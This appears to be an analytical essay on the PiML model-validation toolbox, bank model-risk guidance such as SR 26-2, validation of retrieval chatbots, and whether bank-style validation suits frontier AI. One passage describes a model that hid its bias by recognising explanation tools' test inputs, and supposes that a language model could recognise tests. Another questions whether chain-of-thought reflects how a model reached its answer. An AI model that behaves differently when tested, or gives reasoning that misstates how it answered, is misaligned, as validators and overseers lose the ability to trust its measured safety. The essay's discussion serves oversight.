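GitHub users star projects to bookmark them or show appreciation. PiML had 868 stars in April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PiML (Python Interpretable Machine Learning) toolbox for model development & diagnostics*, an entry in an index of open-source software. Snyk, a security company, reported 1,212 stars late that year in *PiML*, its report on the package. Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,247 on 1 April 2025 and 1,253 in a later listing from around June.

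PiML gained over 40 GitHub stars a month for most of 2024 but fewer than ten a month that winter. The slowdown came before Sudjianto's farewell notice. Snyk had already rated the project's maintenance as inactive, and its last release was in March 2024, so people may have been losing interest because the tool was no longer being updated.

These numbers are respectable for a specialised tool. Two other packages for explaining models, DALEX and DiCE, had about 1,400 stars each in 2025. InterpretML had 6,664, according to Ecosyste.ms, more than five times as many as PiML. But star counts don't show how many of the people behind them are students, how many validate models at banks, or how many have installed the software.

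In 2024, Sudjianto gave GDS Link a much larger number for PiML, more than 300,000 downloads. That does not mean 300,000 people used it. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts for Python software "highly inaccurate". Some of the errors understate a package's popularity. For example, if a bank copied PiML to an internal server once and gave it to 200 validators, the count would rise by one.

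Other errors inflate the count. An automated job that reinstalled PiML every night would add 365 downloads a year without adding a user. According to PyPI Stats, some organisations keep complete copies of the Python Package Index and automatically download each new release. PiML had 34 versions by late 2024, according to Snyk, so these copies alone would have produced many downloads. The project also encourages people to try its examples in Google Colab, an online service where users generally have to reinstall the package in each new session. The true number of users could be a small fraction of 300,000, and the total doesn't show how many of them worked at banks.

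Citation counts measure how often researchers mention the papers. Sudjianto invited GDS Link's listeners to look up his h-index, a score based on how many of a person's papers others cite often, and said it was more like a professor's than an executive's. A high score would support a claim to academic influence, but it would not measure how much validators use his work, because they can use a test for years without citing anyone.

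### Why else the methods might have spread

US banks would have needed ways to test machine learning models even if Sudjianto had stayed at Ford, because regulators expected them to validate their models and lenders had to explain refusals. *Banks tout machine learning amid regulatory concerns*, another Risk.net article, reported that banks were using machine learning to build rival models for validation, which cut the time and resources they spent complying with SR 11-7. Regulation best explains why so many banks had validation teams to teach, though Sudjianto and Zhang may be right that validation is "not merely a regulatory checkbox".

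Sudjianto and colleagues list several alternatives to PiML for testing models, including Microsoft's responsible AI toolbox and a validation toolkit from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. A validator who looks for groups of borrowers for whom a model performs poorly could have learned to do so from any of these. Some of the methods in PiML also came from elsewhere. For example, a bank that trains an explainable boosting machine in PiML is relying on Microsoft's work. PiML's advantages were practical. It was free and convenient, and its developers came from a large bank and ran workshops on it.

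Commercial promotion probably matters more for MoDeVa than for PiML, which had no paid version to sell. Free software can still build its developers' reputations, and Sudjianto later used a GitHub notice to direct PiML's users to a product with paid tiers. If MoDeVa becomes common in banks, it will be hard to tell how much its tests and its marketing each contributed.

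## From bank models to language models and general AI safety

PiML's tests compare a model's prediction with a known outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. A chatbot that answers questions about overdraft fees is harder to evaluate, because customers can ask it anything and it can word a correct answer in many ways. In 2024 Sudjianto and four colleagues proposed a way to validate some language models.

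### Testing a bank's chatbot

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) deals mainly with chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation. Software first finds relevant passages in a fixed collection of documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The collection limits what the chatbot should talk about, and validators can check its answers against it.

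To generate test questions, the validator converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups the passages into topics. The validator samples passages from every topic and asks a language model to write questions about them, some about simple facts and others that require inference or information from more than one document.

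Suppose a bank has 900 passages on mortgages and 100 on wire transfers. A random sample of 50 would include only about five on wire transfers, whereas a validator who samples by topic can take 25 of each. The test questions still come from the bank's own documents, so they will miss customer questions that the documents don't cover. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore add robustness tests with spelling mistakes, misleading information and topics outside those documents.

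They score four things: whether the passages fit the question, whether the answer is grounded in the passages, whether it covers them, and whether it addresses the question. One formula for groundedness is:

groundedness = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, cⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the embedding of one of the answer's k sentences, and cⱼ is the embedding of a sentence in the passages. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The formula finds each answer sentence's closest match in the passages and averages the cosines of those matches. If three sentences have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.7, and the validator should check whether the chatbot made up something in the third sentence.

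Sentences that contradict each other can still have similar embeddings, as "The fee is $25" and "The fee is $35" probably do. Sudjianto and colleagues offer a second method that suits this problem better, which uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

Their measure of completeness has a mathematical flaw. They suggest the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another, but their shortcut for it averages the distances between every passage sentence and every answer sentence. If a passage has two sentences whose embeddings are 1 apart, an answer that repeats both is complete and has a true Wasserstein distance of 0, but the shortcut gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. An answer that repeats only one of the sentences also gets 0.5, so the shortcut can't be used to distinguish a complete answer from half of one.

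Many developers ask a second language model to judge the first one's answers. Sudjianto and colleagues object that the judge may share the first model's errors and that nobody can see how it reaches its verdicts. This criticism is fair, but it partly applies to their own method. Their formulas are easy to follow, but a language model writes the test questions, and the embeddings used in the formulas come from neural networks that are also hard to interpret.

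Much therefore depends on the comparison with human judgments, which has two stages. First, people label a sample of answers as grounded or not, and the validator fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that turns the machine's score into the probability that a person would call the answer grounded. Second, the validator applies conformal prediction to a separate labelled sample, calculating for each answer 1 minus the fitted model's probability for the label the person chose. For 90% confidence, the cutoff q is roughly the 90th percentile of these numbers. A new answer then gets every label whose probability is at least 1 - q.

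If q is 0.7, for instance, a label is included only if its probability is at least 0.3. An answer with a 0.95 probability of being grounded gets only the label "grounded". An answer with a 0.6 probability gets both labels, because 0.6 and 0.4 are both above 0.3, and the bank should send it to a person for review.

The 90% refers to agreement with the human reviewers, who may themselves be wrong about the fee. A bank that switches to a new language model would also need new labels, because the new model's answers may not resemble the labelled ones.

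To find weak areas, the validator compares scores across topics and question types, then across combinations of the two, much as PiML slices borrowers by one or two inputs. The chatbot might handle simple mortgage questions well but fail on those that need two documents. The validator separately checks for offensive language, leaked personal data and answers that change when "woman" replaces "man".

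Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the method with charts, but they don't name the chatbot or the documents, or say how many questions and human labels they used. They also report no results, so readers can't tell how well the scores match human judgment or whether the method catches faults that one that needs fewer resources would miss. They acknowledge that badly chosen topics could leave gaps in the tests, and that a small or uniform group of reviewers would weaken the calibration.

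The paper proposes a plausible way to validate a chatbot that answers from a known set of documents. This is narrower than the claim reported in WatersTechnology's *The bank quant who wants to stop genAI hallucinating*, which says Sudjianto thinks he has found a way to validate large language models. Sudjianto's job at H2O.ai also gave him a commercial interest in the subject.

### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

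Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning showed how the model reached its answer, a validator could read it much as they would read the curves of a GAMI-Net.

Sudjianto evidently doubts that a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Reletter's listing of his newsletter, *Agus's Substack*, includes an early 2026 post called "Your AI 'Reasoned' Its Way to an Answer It Already Knew", which refers readers to a paper with experiments on 14 tasks. The title extends his complaint about LIME and SHAP, that a plausible account may not describe what the model did, to written reasoning.

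*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), by other researchers, provides evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. On most tasks, the probes did so with an AUC above 90.

That result is striking, but a predictable answer does not prove that the reasoning was useless. A teacher can often predict what a good student will conclude, though the student may still need to do the working. A more direct test is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) describes a confusing back-and-forth between studies of AI reasoning. Validators have good reason to test a model's stated reasoning before accepting it as an explanation, but "already knew"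 is too strong as a general claim.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 but kept much of its substance. The new guidance does not settle how banks should validate a chatbot. The agencies still describe effective challenge, conceptual soundness, outcome analysis, monitoring and an inventory of models as sound practice, and they still want banks to validate a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds the code. They also mention interpretability measures as one way to assess conceptual soundness. This is a small step towards Sudjianto's position, although they express no preference for inherently interpretable models.

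In other ways SR 26-2 is looser. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They let the frequency of validation vary with the model, whereas the 2011 text called for a review at least once a year. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, if it takes extra care. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices.

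A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers other machine learning, such as a GAMI-Net that predicts default, but not a chatbot that explains a loan refusal to the applicant.

Under the same footnote, banks' own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on anything the guidance does not cover. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still address these risks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to work out how to handle agentic AI for themselves. Both points are fair, since banks remain responsible for these systems but have no agreed standard for validating them.

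The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by late November.

By June, examiners were still raising AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September, an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The federal agencies had excluded agentic AI, but a group of attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction, according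 to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary chatbots. The OCC wrote it mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It creates no new expectations for banks (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026).

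### Five objections to a wider use

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general models, also have to decide whether a model is safe to release, and banks have long experience with that kind of decision. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners have tools they can use on AI. Harker was writing about banks, as were Sudjianto and colleagues in 2024. Their paper made no claims about frontier AI, so the objections below apply to extending the approach, not to the paper itself.

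**A general model has no fixed intended use.** The same language model can write software, summarise contracts and give medical advice, so a validator has no single purpose to test it against. Banks already face a version of this problem, which Xiao's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes as a race to understand "multi-purpose bots". They can validate each use separately. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may, under the OCC's framework, write down what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. This works for a bank that controls its own chatbot, but it helps a frontier developer much less, because millions of customers choose the uses and some may want to do harm.

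**The design is too opaque to assess.** A validator can check whether each curve in a GAMI-Net makes sense, but can't do the same with a language model's billions of weights. Hsu argues in *AI actionability over interpretability* that people should stop trying to interpret AI models as they do conventional ones, and should use them in ways that let someone fix what goes wrong. That seems sensible for a chatbot, because if it quotes an old fee, the bank can find the outdated document and replace it. But Hsu also considers the model's written reasoning a promising technique, and if Sudjianto is right about that reasoning, a repair based on it could miss the real cause. Hsu's other suggestion, tracing what an agent does, is safer because a record of actions doesn't depend on how the model explains them.

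A model may behave differently under test. Sudjianto and Zhang had already cited a simple case, in which Slack and colleagues hid a model's bias from LIME and SHAP by making it detect the artificial inputs those tools use and give unbiased outputs for them. A capable language model might learn to recognise tests without any developer intending it. Its scores would then reflect only its behaviour under test, and the conformal guarantee would fail because later answers would no longer resemble the labelled ones. Adding more test questions of the same recognisable kind would not help. Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by using real requests, and can keep monitoring the model after release. Both are good precautions, but monitoring may reveal a harmful action only after the model has taken it.

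**Agents act, and they change after approval.** A default model produces a number for the bank to act on, whereas an agent might send the payment itself. Its vendor might also update it the week after the bank approved it. Sudjianto ruled out continuous learning for loan models, but a bank can't always stop a vendor from changing its product. The OCC suggests judging an agent by its authority and the consequences of failure. By that standard, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank can also reassess a system after a material change. This is the most convincing reply, because a bank can restrict an agent's access to payments without understanding how the agent works. It is less convincing for agents that need wide access to be useful, as those that write and run software often do.

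**Some harms can't be absorbed like credit losses.** Suppose a bank expects 2% of $1 billion in loans to default and 3% do. It loses up to $10 million more than planned, which it can cover from profits or capital. Similarly, a 90% prediction range is expected to miss one outcome in ten. Nobody should accept that miss rate from a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Outcome analysis doesn't help either, because there is no record of such disasters to compare with a forecast.

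Defenders of the banking approach can point out that banks also prepare for rare disasters by running stress tests. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework considers reversibility when rating risk and suggests monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm. But the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed in a housing crash, and mortgage defaults are much better understood than AI catastrophes. The objection to the banking approach therefore holds against any argument that a model is safe because its measured failure rate is low. It does not hold against giving validators the power to refuse a model, which is more important when the harm would be permanent.

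### Authority is easier to transfer than statistics

Frontier developers could benefit most from the parts of bank validation that don't rely on loan records. An inventory could list every model, including those only staff can use, along with its owner and the tools it can access. Reviewers who don't report to the team launching a model could examine it before release. Others could monitor it in use, and a named person could have the authority and technical means to shut it off. In its framework, the OCC suggests that banks test their arrangements for suspending more consequential or autonomous systems, which is good advice for any company that runs agents.

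The statistical tests have a much narrower use. Weak-spot analysis and calibration to human judgments could help a frontier developer check a product with a defined task, such as answering questions about a manual. They can't show that a general model is safe across uses nobody has listed.

Validators' independence needs particular care. The OCC's framework allows the independence, scope and frequency of validation to vary with factors such as a system's consequences and how fast it changes. That may be reasonable for a low-risk chatbot at a bank, where examiners can still ask what the validators found and what the bank did about it. But a frontier developer with no outside examiner could appoint excellent validators and then overrule them whenever a release was late.
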